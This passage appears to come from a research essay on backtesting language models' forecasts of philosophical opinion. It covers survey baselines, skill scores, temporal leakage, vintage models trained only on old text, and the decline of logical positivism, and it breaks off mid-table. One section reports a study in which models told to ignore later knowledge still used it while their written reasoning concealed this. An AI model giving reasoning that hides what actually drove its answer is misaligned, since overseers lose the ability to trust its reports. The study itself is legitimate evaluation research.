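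Even with names removed, a model may recognise a well-known philosopher from the prose or the examples. The evaluator can ask the model to guess each article's author, and can then paraphrase the articles whose authors it identifies and test it again. If the model scores poorly from arguments alone, it may be bad at judging arguments, or arguments may have had little to do with the shift.

To tell these apart, the evaluator can split each historical shift into conversion and replacement. Imagine a field of 100 philosophers in which 50 accept a view. Over twenty years, 70 of them stay and 30 leave, and 30 others join:

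| Group | Accept at the start | Accept at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 who stay | 35 | 38 | +3 |
| 30 who leave, and the 30 who join | 15 | 21 | +6 |
| Whole field | 50 | 59 | +9 |

A third of this shift came from philosophers changing their minds, and two-thirds came from hiring and retirement. If a model predicts the effect of hiring and retirement well but predicts changes of mind no better than chance, it has probably learned demographic trends. The most informative changes of mind are those where the person had something to lose. Frank Jackson, for instance, became famous for an argument that physical facts leave out what it is like to see colour, and later rejected its conclusion, which hiring and retirement can't explain.

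For this check, the evaluator needs to follow the same people over time, which is difficult because many philosophers don't answer surveys. Someone who appears only in the later survey may have been in the profession all along and skipped the earlier one. Published work covers a longer period, but most philosophers never publish their view on the same question twice.

The evaluator can also compare communities that have little contact with each other. If philosophers with different teachers, journals and job markets come to accept the same view, a cause found in only one of those communities can't explain the agreement. Peirce was impressed for the same reason when unrelated methods gave the same speed of light. Differences between communities are informative too. In 2009, philosophers in the United States leaned towards the Millian view of names, on which a name's meaning is just the thing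 it names. Those in continental Europe leaned towards the Fregean view, on which a name also has a sense, or way of presenting that thing. Both groups could read the same arguments, so something else probably explains part of the difference.

Separate communities may still be influenced by the same thing, such as a scientific discovery or a change in public morals, so their agreement doesn't prove that philosophical arguments were responsible. Isolated communities are also hard to find today, because philosophers around the world read the same English-language journals. This is less of a problem for backtests on earlier centuries, because philosophers writing in Chinese in 1800 had read very little by those writing in English. The evaluator would first have to find questions that both groups were asking.

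## Setting the baseline a forecaster must beat

Suppose that in 2009 a model had assigned a probability of 0.95, for each PhilPapers question, to the most popular answer still being the most popular in 2020. Among the 29 questions with comparable results for both years, the most popular answer changed on only two, about aesthetic value and moral motivation, so the model's Brier score would have been about 0.065. That looks much better than the 0.12 that Ghenis reports for combined forecasts on public platforms, but the model would have needed no knowledge of philosophy.

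A raw score depends on both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the questions. To separate the two, an evaluator can compare the model's score with that of a very simple forecasting rule on the same questions. The obvious rule here is the persistence forecast, which predicts that opinion will stay as it is now.

### The skill score

The usual way to make this comparison is the skill score:

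skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

Both scores measure error, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse than the baseline has negative skill.

On the PhilPapers question about logic, for example, support for classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8%. The persistence forecast of 51.6% was off by 11.8 points, a squared error of 139.2. A forecaster who had predicted 45% would have been off by 5.2 points, a squared error of 27.0. That forecaster's skill would be 1 − 27.0/139.2 = 0.81.

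Suppose the same forecaster predicted that support for compatibilism about free will would fall from 59.1% to 55%, but it rose to 62.8%. The forecaster's squared error is 60.8 and the baseline's is 13.7, so the skill is −3.4. Averaging the two skill scores gives −1.3, which makes the forecaster look much worse than the baseline. But if we add up the squared errors for both questions before dividing, we get 1 − 87.8/152.9 = 0.43.

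Adding up the errors across questions before computing the skill score is better, because otherwise the questions on which opinion hardly moved dominate the result. A single question's score is also undefined when the baseline's error is zero, as it was for virtue ethics, which had 18.2% support in both years.

A base-rate forecast can be harder to beat than persistence. In the invented case of 100 disputes from 1926, philosophers had settled 20 by 2026. Predicting that none would be settled gives a Brier score of 0.20, while giving every dispute a 20% chance gives 0.16. A model that scored 0.18 would have a skill of 0.10 against the first rule and about −0.13 against the second. An evaluator should report both skill scores, and should estimate the base rate from an earlier period, since nobody in 1926 could have known the 20% figure.

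### How little moved in eleven years

Between 2009 and 2020, no position in the comparable departments had a swing of more than 7.5 points. If we drop everyone who gave some other response and rescale the remaining answers to 100%, moral realism rises from 67% to 70%, and scientific realism (roughly, the view that our best scientific theories describe the world as it is) stays at 87%.

Across the 21 questions with two possible answers, the rescaled shares changed by 2.8 points on average, which is the most error a better forecaster could have removed from a prediction of no change. Some of that change wasn't a real shift in opinion. If we treat the respondents as random samples, chance alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points.

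Only 27% of the philosophers in the comparable departments completed the 2020 survey, which limited how accurate any forecast of its results could be. A forecaster who knew what every philosopher in those departments thought would still have missed the published figures by roughly 1.5 points and had a skill of less than 0.5 against persistence (predicting no change). So it is not very surprising that the forecast based on philosophers' ages did slightly worse than persistence.

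### Philosophers guessing what philosophers think

The persistence forecast has a big advantage in this test because a survey had already measured opinion in 2009. Without that survey, a forecaster would have had to guess the starting point, and as we have seen, philosophers often guess it wrong.

Bourget and Chalmers collected philosophers' guesses in 2009 through a second survey, the Metasurvey. For a question with two answers, each respondent gave three percentages, one for each answer and one for all other responses combined. Respondents could skip questions and got no reward for accuracy. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers explain that they considered a prize for the best predictions but didn't want to encourage guessing by people who had no idea.

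Of the 727 participants, 216 belonged to the group whose opinions they were predicting. They greatly underestimated how many of their colleagues would reject the options offered or have no view, so Bourget and Chalmers removed those responses and rescaled the rest. Even then, the average error was 14.79 percentage points, roughly the difference between an even split and a 65–35 majority on a two-answer question.

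The next table compares some of the average guesses with the actual results, all rescaled in this way. The last column uses the comparable departments in 2020.

| View | Average guess in 2009 | Result in 2009 | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Scientific realism | 67.0% | 86.6% | 87.4% |
| There is an analytic–synthetic distinction | 50.0% | 70.6% | 75.5% |
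| Non-Humean view of laws | 52.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Naturalism about philosophical method | 67.0% | 65.8% | 65.6% |

On most questions philosophers underestimated the size of the majority. This may be partly because people who don't know the answer guess something near 50%, which pulls the average towards the middle. But on four questions they were wrong about which view was most popular, and guessing near the middle doesn't explain why they expected two-thirds of their colleagues to be subjectivists about aesthetic value. Famous arguments may also have misled them. W. V. Quine's article attacking the analytic–synthetic distinction is one of the best known of the 20th century, and people who remember the attack may assume that it succeeded.

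On average, respondents underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4, so wishful thinking doesn't seem to explain their errors. Younger philosophers were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.286 between accuracy and year of birth. Philosophers outside the target departments were a little less accurate than those inside.

We can put these guesses on the same scale as the persistence forecast by looking only at the 21 two-answer questions:

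| Forecast | What it was predicting | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every view | 2009 survey | 17.4 |
| An individual philosopher's guess | 2009 survey | 16.5 |
| The average of all the philosophers' guesses | 2009 survey | 10.0 |
| The 2009 result | 2020 survey | 2.8 |

An individual philosopher guessed philosophers' current opinions barely better than someone who answered 50% to everything, with a skill of about 0.05 (using average errors instead of squared ones). Averaging the guesses cancelled many of the individual mistakes and raised the skill to 0.43. But an eleven-year-old survey predicted those opinions much better than the philosophers' guesses did.

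Forecasting later opinion takes two abilities, estimating current opinion and predicting how it will change. A model could easily beat human experts at the first by counting what people have published, and an evaluator who looked only at total error might mistake this for foresight. The simplest remedy is to give the model the starting percentages and score it only against persistence, the forecast that those percentages will stay the same. In the positivism case, the developer has to label opinion in 1935 and 1965 by the same procedure, or the difference between procedures will look like a change of opinion.

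Philosophers may know their colleagues' views better now that the 2009 results are famous, but nobody has checked. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), the planning document for the second survey, dropped the Metasurvey on the grounds that it would be less interesting once people knew the first results.

### Forecasters on Metaculus

People outside that exercise did try to predict the 2020 survey. Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts into a community prediction. Its users opened a series of questions about the survey in December 2019, and the three below had closed by the start of August 2020, more than two months before the survey began.

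Metaculus' *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (2019) included a question by the user Pablo (2019) on whether some future AI systems will be conscious, one by the user Tamay (2019) on whether philosophers would choose immortality, and one on the ethics of eating animals and animal products.

| Question | Forecasters | Community prediction | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some future AI systems will be conscious | 59 | 52.7% | 39.19% | 13.5 |
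| Eating animals and animal products is impermissible | 64 | 42.7% | 18.4% | 24.3 |
| Would choose immortality | 66 | 45.4% | 44.92% | 0.5 |

The average error is 12.8 points, against 15.8 for someone who answered 50% each time, which gives a skill of about 0.2. None of these questions was in the 2009 survey, so the forecasters had no earlier result to copy.

Three questions are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and each result depends on what is counted. For example, the 18.4% is the share of philosophers who favoured veganism, meaning they objected to eating both animals and animal products. Another 26.5% favoured vegetarianism. If forecasters took the question to be about eating animals, their forecast should be compared with the combined 44.9%, which reduces their error from 24.3 points to about 2.

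The forecast on immortality was nearly perfect only because volunteers raised the result. Without them, the result would have been about 38% and the error roughly 7 points. On AI consciousness, the forecasters may have repeated a mistake from the Metasurvey by forgetting about people with no firm view. Only 26.8% of respondents rejected consciousness in future AI systems, and 59% of those who took a side accepted it.

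These ambiguities matter more in training than on a website, because a developer who scored a model against the vegan figure might penalise it for correctly forecasting what philosophers think.

### How well language models forecast

Language models have become good at forecasting ordinary events. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. With superforecasters as the baseline, the model's skill was about −0.25. Using a straight-line projection, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. Models have improved quickly since then, so a developer should probably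 assume that the best are now at least close to superforecasters on such questions.

It is unclear how much of this ability carries over to philosophy. ForecastBench began in 2024, so the questions behind those scores had all resolved within about a year and a half. Many were about things like prices and elections, where forecasters have plenty of past cases to learn from and often a market price to consult, but they would have neither for a 30-year forecast about philosophy.

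The PhilPapers surveys can't easily show whether a current model can forecast philosophical opinion, because both sets of results have been online for years. A model that gives the right figures for 2020 may be reproducing them from its training data. A fair test needs either a model whose training data ended before the 2020 survey or a third survey that hasn't happened yet. In either case, the model should be given the earlier percentages and scored on how much it improves on persistence, the forecast that those percentages won't change.

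### Choosing how far ahead to look

Opinion can move further over a longer horizon, but how much further depends on whether it keeps moving in the same direction. Suppose a typical view really shifts by 2 points in 11 years. If it keeps moving in the same direction, it will shift by about 18 points in a century. If each 11-year shift is equally likely to go either way, the shifts partly cancel, and the typical shift after a century is only about 6 points (2 times the square root of 100/11).

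A forecaster could probably beat the persistence forecast by more than the PhilPapers questions suggest, because the editors chose topics still under discussion in 2009. A sample of claims from the journals of 1926 would include some that philosophers have since dropped entirely, and the persistence forecast would fail badly on those.

The longer the forecast horizon, the fewer historical periods there are to test forecasts on. *Mind*, one of the oldest philosophy journals in English, began in 1876. The 150 years since then contain thirteen separate periods of 11 years, five of 30 years, and only one of a century.

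Asking more questions about the same century adds limited information because their outcomes are related. For instance, when philosophers gave up the positivists' criterion of meaning, they also became more willing to discuss metaphysics and ethics. Under the earlier formula for philosophers with shared training, 300 questions whose outcomes have an average correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as ten independent questions.

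Horizons of around 30 to 50 years therefore seem the most useful for backtests. An evaluator can also score the same forecasts after 10, 30 and 50 years, with a separate baseline for each date. A model that matches the persistence baseline at 10 years and clearly beats it at 50 may have found an argument that took philosophers decades to accept. It could also have detected a slow demographic trend, so the test with names and careers removed is still necessary.

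## Building a language model that does not know what came later

A backtest over 30 or 50 years needs a model trained on no text from those years, but an ordinary language model's training data covers all of them. If a developer asks a current model to forecast the future of logical positivism as if it were 1935, the model can draw on decades of later writing about how the movement ended. This problem is called temporal leakage, in which information from after the cutoff date reaches a model or test meant to exclude it.

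### Why a model can't forget on request

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, with nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The models had probably read the answers to 201 of the questions, while the other 276 resolved after all the models' training data ended. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it removed only 48% of their advantage on the first group.

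The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions about the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have read about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it used later knowledge. Most of the reasoning in this experiment mentioned nothing from after the stated date, yet the forecasts were still too good. Models trained to reason at length showed the fewest signs of later knowledge in their reasoning but kept the largest advantage from it. The instruction also worked much worse for politics than for business, perhaps because people write so much about elections. It would probably also work poorly for a famous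 episode like the decline of positivism, which textbooks often retell.

According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), these instructions fail because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from before the limit. The paper's own system splits a model's reasons into separate claims, dates each one, and bases the forecast only on those from before the limit. This should catch explicit references to later events, but a model trained on text that reveals how a debate ended might still select the early facts that point to that outcome.

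*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows with simple algebra that even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a forecast's score. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would give a probability of 0.4 that positivism will decline. Positivism did decline, so the squared error is 0.36. If a vague memory raises the forecast to 0.7, halfway to the true outcome of 1, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome leaves (1 − w)² of the error, so moving it just 30% of the way removes about half.

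Zhang and Stadie's methods can sometimes estimate the size of a leak, but they need questions from both before and after the model's cutoff. All of 20th-century philosophy predates a current model's cutoff, so the developer could not use these methods to correct the model's score.

Another option is to fine-tune a modern model on old text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) did this with passages from 1905 to 1914 in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* A program that estimates the date of prose placed the model's writing in the right period. But when experts had to find the real passage among four, they chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30% of the time. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating the past reliably may require training on period text from the start. There is also no clear reason why fine-tuning would remove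 what a model already knows, which matters for ProgressGym's historical models because they began as modern ones.

### Collecting and dating the text

The alternative is to train a vintage language model from scratch. The largest well-documented one is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, all meant to date from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913.

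Copyright partly determines the cutoff. Talkie's developers chose the end of 1930 because works from that year had just entered the public domain in the United States. Under the same rule, a developer who wanted a 1935 cutoff would have to wait until 2031 or find another legal source of text. Language also limits what a model can learn about a debate. Talkie's corpus is mainly English, but the positivists in Vienna wrote mostly in German before 1931.

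Nearly all of this text comes from scans of printed pages, which a program has to turn into characters. The program makes many mistakes, especially on worn pages and complicated layouts. Levine and colleagues trained models on machine-read and human-transcribed versions of the same texts. With the same amount of computing, models trained on the machine-read text reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on the human transcription. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcribers are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts into old documents, so talkie's developers are building their own transcriber for historical text.

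The next step is to remove everything written after the cutoff. This is hard because library catalogues often give misleading dates. TypewriterLM's developers found that the catalogue for their largest source often dates a journal's later volumes by the year the journal began. One American series on mineral resources started in 1882, so a later volume that described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 got through the filter. An early version of the model probably learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

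Developers can also search for words that didn't exist before the cutoff, but this produces false alarms. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports examples from a corpus of Polish text up to 1918: "Stalin" as a surname in the press of 1914, and a loan from 1908 with repayments until 1968. For philosophy, the more worrying mistake is missing later texts. An article on free will from 1955 might contain no word that was unusual in 1930, so a filter based on vocabulary would let it through.

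Talkie's developers used a filter of this general kind, which looks for telltale short phrases, but it missed some documents. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie answered Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. The model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

### Training it to predict and to answer

Before training, the developer needs a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens. It normally uses a fixed list of common words and word pieces, compiled by counting them in a large body of text. If that text is modern, the list may include "internet" or "Nazi" as single tokens, which gives the model a small hint about the future. TypewriterLM's developers avoided this by building a list of 32,000 tokens from their own historical corpus.

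In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts its parameters when it is wrong. A common guideline is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Talkie has exactly 20, but TypewriterLM has only about 7.5, so its developers made about 2.6 passes through the corpus. The amount of text written before 1914 is fixed, while developers of modern models can collect more text from the web.

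A pretrained model only continues documents. To make it answer questions, developers usually train it on examples written by modern people or modern AIs. If the model was pretrained only on old text, this can bring back the modern influence its developers had kept out. Talkie's developers made their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. They then had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the answers Claude rated higher. Talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. An earlier, smaller version answered in listicles after this training.

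The judge could cause a bigger problem in a philosophical backtest. Claude, the judge, was trained on text about how the debate over positivism ended. If it tended to rate arguments against positivism as better reasoned, training on its ratings would leak information about the outcome into talkie, even if no later event was mentioned. Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use vintage models as the judges.

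TypewriterLM's developers were stricter. In their training examples, every answer comes from a passage in a historical document and may use only words from that passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They still used modern models to help write some of the questions and select the examples, so the process isn't completely free of modern influence. The restriction doesn't seem to have weakened the model much, because one version of TypewriterLM followed instructions about as well as the larger talkie on three of four measures. The stricter method is probably the better choice for testing philosophical foresight.

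### Surprisal as a test of the cutoff

One way to check the finished model is to measure how well it predicts descriptions of events from different years. If it gives a word a probability of 1/8, the word's surprisal is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Less probable words have higher surprisal. For a whole description, the usual measure is

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

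A byte is about one character of English. Dividing by length makes it possible to compare long descriptions with short ones, and to compare models that split text into different tokens.

If a model was trained on nothing written after its cutoff, descriptions of later events should have higher surprisal. TypewriterLM's developers tested this with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Their model averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, while talkie averaged 1.14 and 1.61. A modern model's surprisal was roughly constant across the centuries. Over a 100-character description, an extra 0.37 bits per byte adds up to 37 bits, making the description over 100 billion times less probable.

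A rise in surprisal at events after the cutoff date is good evidence that most later text is missing from the training data, but it can't show that all of it is. Talkie's surprisal rises clearly after 1930 even though information about Roosevelt and the United Nations leaked into its training data. The average surprisal covers hundreds of events, so a few leaks hardly change it.

To find out what such a test detects, the developer of *Lüshi-1840*, the Classical Chinese model, trained small models that differed mainly in their training text. Adding court records from after 1820, which made up less than 3% of the corpus, removed about half of the rise in surprisal. The models' surprisal began to differ on text from the 1820s, where the added records start. So the test seems to measure how well the corpus covers each period rather than when its text was written. A model could show a rise after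 1930 because its corpus had little news from later years, even if the corpus also contained a few philosophy articles from the 1950s.

TypewriterLM's developers also asked the models directly about events. By a strict standard, TypewriterLM answered at most 0.1% of questions about later events correctly, and talkie answered none. But TypewriterLM answered only 6.2% correctly for events before its cutoff, and talkie 34.5%. A model that retains little of its training text can fail a question about 1950 even if that text contained the answer.

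Questions aimed at one suspected leak may work better. The training text for an early version of the Chinese model was supposed to stop at 1840. Given a list of emperors' reign names up to that date, the model ranked the first character of the next reign name, used from 1851, as the most likely continuation. None of the other tests on the model exposed this contamination. For a model with a cutoff of 1935, a developer could give it "Two Dogmas of", from the title of Quine's 1951 article, and check how much probability it assigns to "Empiricism" as the next word.

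### Later opinions in old books

Some leaks come from later text inside old documents. A publisher may reprint a book from 1910 with an introduction from 1960 that explains which of its arguments survived. In the Chinese corpus, one ancient medical text still contained 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. Translations can also be much later than the originals. Kocur found eleven volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s, in a corpus that was supposed to end in 1918. English versions of several of the positivists' German papers come from a 1959 collection introduced by A. J. Ayer. A developer who dated them by the papers' original publication could include Ayer's view of how the movement had turned out.

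The selection of documents can also reveal the future, even if none of the text was written later. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that archives reflect what people chose to produce and preserve. Suppose two schools of philosophy published equal amounts in the 1920s, but one later became famous, and libraries kept and scanned 90% of its work compared with 30% of the other's. The corpus would contain three times as much writing from the famous school. A model that predicted success for whichever school had more text in the corpus would appear to have forecast the outcome.

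No test of surprisal or recall would detect whether the corpus favors authors who later became famous. The best protection is probably to use complete runs of journals, because a whole volume includes the forgotten authors along with the famous ones. The developer could also compare the mix of authors in the corpus with publishers' catalogues from the time. Neither method helps with work that editors rejected or journals that nobody kept.

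The forecasting questions can also leak their answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A test in 2025 can score this question only if the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In philosophy, "Will anyone ever refute this theory?" has the same defect, since a developer can score it only if somebody has. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose possible answers could all be confirmed by the time of the test. "Will most philosophers reject this theory in 1965?" meets that standard.

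Giving the model a search engine limited to old pages would create another leak. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Even if the pages were old, a present-day search engine had ranked them. A search engine for a 1935 test would have to rank pages without relying on which philosophers are famous now.

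### Long horizons or capable models

An early cutoff gives the developer many decades of later opinion to test against, but it leaves the model with much less text to learn from. The next table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. TypewriterLM's developers ran all the tests.

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Years from then to 2026 | ARC-Challenge |
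|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 126 | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 113 | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 96 | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 or earlier | 7 or more | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 or earlier | 1 or more | 51.6% |

TypewriterLM does only slightly better than guessing and about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with less than a quarter as many parameters. Its low scores are partly due to the tests, which are written in modern English and sometimes require modern knowledge. On a separate common-sense test, rewriting the questions in old-fashioned prose raised TypewriterLM's accuracy from 36% to 40% and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 66% to 54%. Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie with the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on knowledge questions, but removing those that would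 have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Vintage models have limited knowledge even of their own period. In *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests of how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on period knowledge, while the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94.4.

This weakness makes a failed backtest hard to interpret. If talkie can't predict the decline of a philosophical theory, the decline may have been unpredictable, or talkie may be unable to follow the arguments. The developer in the 1935 example wanted a model that could reason for several pages about a theory of meaning. But when Levine and colleagues gave their vintage models examples of computer code, the only new programs the models wrote correctly were one-liners or small changes to the examples.

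A developer could also use models with later cutoffs. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. ChronoGPT has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. A version with a 2008 cutoff could forecast both PhilPapers surveys without having seen either one, but opinion changed so little between the surveys that they would be a weak test of forecasting skill. The ChronoGPT models are also small by current standards.

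The most capable models have the least time between their training cutoff and the present, and developers can't always trust the stated cutoffs. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could give the date of a meeting between Biden and Xi that November, although it may have guessed. They suggest testing models only on events that happened at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release. For a model released this year, that leaves almost no change in philosophical opinion to forecast.

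Larger vintage models would make the choice easier. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a successor to talkie at about the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. It does not seem to have appeared by early December, and in September Yakura and colleagues still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Levine and colleagues also estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a big improvement but still far behind current ones.

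In the meantime, a developer can supply some of the missing philosophy in the prompt. They could give a model with a 1930 cutoff a few of the positivists' papers from 1931 to 1935 before asking for its forecast. This updates the model on one debate without new training, and the developer can add or remove an objection to see whether the forecast changes. The main limit is the length of the context window. TypewriterLM's holds only 8,192 tokens, enough for one short article and perhaps a reply.

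## Backtesting on the decline of logical positivism

Nobody seems to have published a backtest on the decline of logical positivism. The closest work is probably by Levine and colleagues, who studied talkie, a language model whose training text ends in 1930. They measured its surprisal at historical events, not its forecasts of philosophical opinion. Talkie's cutoff is also slightly too early for this backtest. According to Passmore's encyclopedia article *Logical Positivism* (1967), A. E. Blumberg and Herbert Feigl named the movement in 1931.

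### How the criterion of meaning failed

The positivists' criterion of meaning was at first very strict. In December 1929 Ludwig Wittgenstein told two members of the Vienna Circle, the discussion group at the centre of the movement, that the sense of a statement is the method of its verification. On the strict reading, a statement that isn't true by definition has meaning only if a finite number of observations could prove it. But no finite number of observations can prove that arsenic is always poisonous, so the strict reading makes laws of nature meaningless.

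Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, replied that laws are rules of inference, not statements. Rudolf Carnap and others wanted a weaker criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006) reports that Carnap later dated their opposition to the strict version to about 1931.

The objection that the criterion fails its own test was also known by 1935, when Carnap answered it. He treated the criterion as a proposal for the language of science, which can be useful or useless but not true or false. A model with a 1935 cutoff could therefore have copied both the objection and the reply from its training text, but it would have had to work out the later failures itself.

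In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the English philosopher A. J. Ayer proposed that a statement is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply alone. But the other premises can be anything. *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of lecture notes, illustrates an objection by Isaiah Berlin with the sentence "The Absolute is lazy". (The Absolute is some philosophers' name for reality as a single whole.) If we add the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red", the two sentences imply "This is red", which the added premise doesn't imply alone. So the sentence about the Absolute is meaningful by Ayer's criterion, and the same method works for any sentence.

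In his second edition, in 1946, Ayer restricted the extra premises. A statement passes directly if it adds to what some observation statements imply about other observations. It passes indirectly if it does this with the help of premises that are true by definition or have already passed. The logician Alonzo Church found a counterexample in a 1949 review. Let p, q and r be observation statements, none of which implies another, and let s be any sentence at all. Church's argument uses the compound sentence C, "either (not-p and q) or (r and not-s)":

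1. If p is true, the first half of C is false, so r must be true. C therefore implies r with the help of p, and p alone doesn't imply r. So C passes directly.
2. If s is true, the second half of C is false, so q must be true. If C doesn't imply q by itself, then s passes indirectly, because C is now an allowed premise.
3. If C does imply q by itself, then so does its second half. In that case r and not-s together imply q, which r alone doesn't, so not-s passes directly.

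Either s or its denial therefore counts as meaningful, even if s is "The Absolute is lazy".

Carl Hempel, another member of the movement, surveyed these attempts in 1950 and concluded that it was "useless to continue to search" for a criterion based on what a statement implies about observations. He still had some hope of defining meaningful statements as those translatable into a language built from observation terms, but gave that up in 1951. The same year, W. V. Quine attacked the other half of the criterion in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism," arguing that nobody had explained, without circularity, what makes a statement true by definition.

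This was less final than it sounds. Carnap proposed a new criterion in 1956 that tests individual terms instead of whole sentences. David Kaplan devised counterexamples to it, and in 1976 Richard Creath argued that it either escaped them or needed only a natural repair. But the criterion had already dropped out of most discussions in the early 1960s, partly because of wider doubts about truth by definition and partly because Carnap's whole approach had begun to seem too formal and too modest in its aims. A model good at finding counterexamples might have predicted another round of repairs. To predict the loss of interest, it would also have needed some ability to tell when philosophers give up on a project.

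The change of opinion is hard to date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Empiricism* (another name for the movement), a great many philosophers opposed it by 1960, and it ended in about 1970. Passmore called it "dead, or as dead as a philosophical movement ever becomes" in 1967. The journals shifted earlier. *4.5 Logic and Mathematics* shows that work on definitions, much of it probably an attempt to make positivism succeed, peaked in 1934 at 5.2% of articles. Discussion of the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths peaked in 1949, two years before Quine attacked it.

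### Politics and exile

Events that no one could have predicted from philosophical arguments also affected the Vienna Circle. A former student murdered Schlick in 1936, and most of the other members had left Austria by 1940. Exile ended the Circle but probably helped spread its ideas, since Carnap, Feigl and Hempel all later taught at American universities.

Reisch (2005) describes how logical positivism arrived in America with an active interest in politics and social reform, and lost it during the Cold War of the 1950s under pressures that included scrutiny by the FBI. This explains the loss of the political programme better than it explains the failure of the verification criterion. Church's counterexample doesn't depend on politics, and Carnap's side of the Vienna Circle had rejected the strict version of the criterion long before the Cold War. But politics could help explain why fewer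 people wanted to repair the criterion after 1956, since a technical project with no social purpose may attract fewer people.

Politics may have influenced the movement's critics as well. *The Paranoid Style in American History of Science* (2012) finds traces of the fear of sudden conversion to communism in Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which helped turn philosophers against positivism. Other historians think the Cold War favoured the positivists. A review of John McCumber's *The Philosophy Scare* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions whether the positivists could have escaped the stigma of atheism so easily, and whether their views really dominated American departments in the 1950s. If the same pressures could have led to either outcome, knowing about them would not have helped a forecaster much.

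The available data can't settle how much institutions mattered. In *2.5 Dewey and Pragmatism*, Weatherson accepts that his topic model can't clearly test Katzav and Vaesen's claim that journal editors promoted analytic philosophy. Comparing countries would be a useful check. If philosophers at Oxford, where the FBI had little influence, dropped the criterion at the same time and for the same stated reasons as Americans, the Cold War is unlikely to be the main cause.

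### Six questions for 1935

The developer in the 1935 example asked how likely it was that most philosophers would have given up logical positivism by 1965. This is a bad question because the movement probably never had the support of most philosophers in either Europe or America, and people can't give up a view they never held. If the question means "Will most philosophers reject positivism in 1965?", then a persistence forecast gets it right, since most philosophers already rejected it in 1935. Only someone who had heard about a famous decline would have asked whether philosophers would give positivism up.

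A safer method is to take the claims from a source of the time. The developer could list every general thesis in Blumberg and Feigl's 1931 article and ask the same question about each, including any that later historians ignore. The questions should use only terms that a reader in 1935 would understand. The developer should also state whose opinion counts, where the answer will come from, and what happens if that source doesn't exist. Someone who hasn't looked up the outcomes should set any thresholds.

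Here are six questions that roughly meet these standards. "The journals" means a fixed list of journals that were already publishing in 1935.

| Question for the model | How to settle it | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
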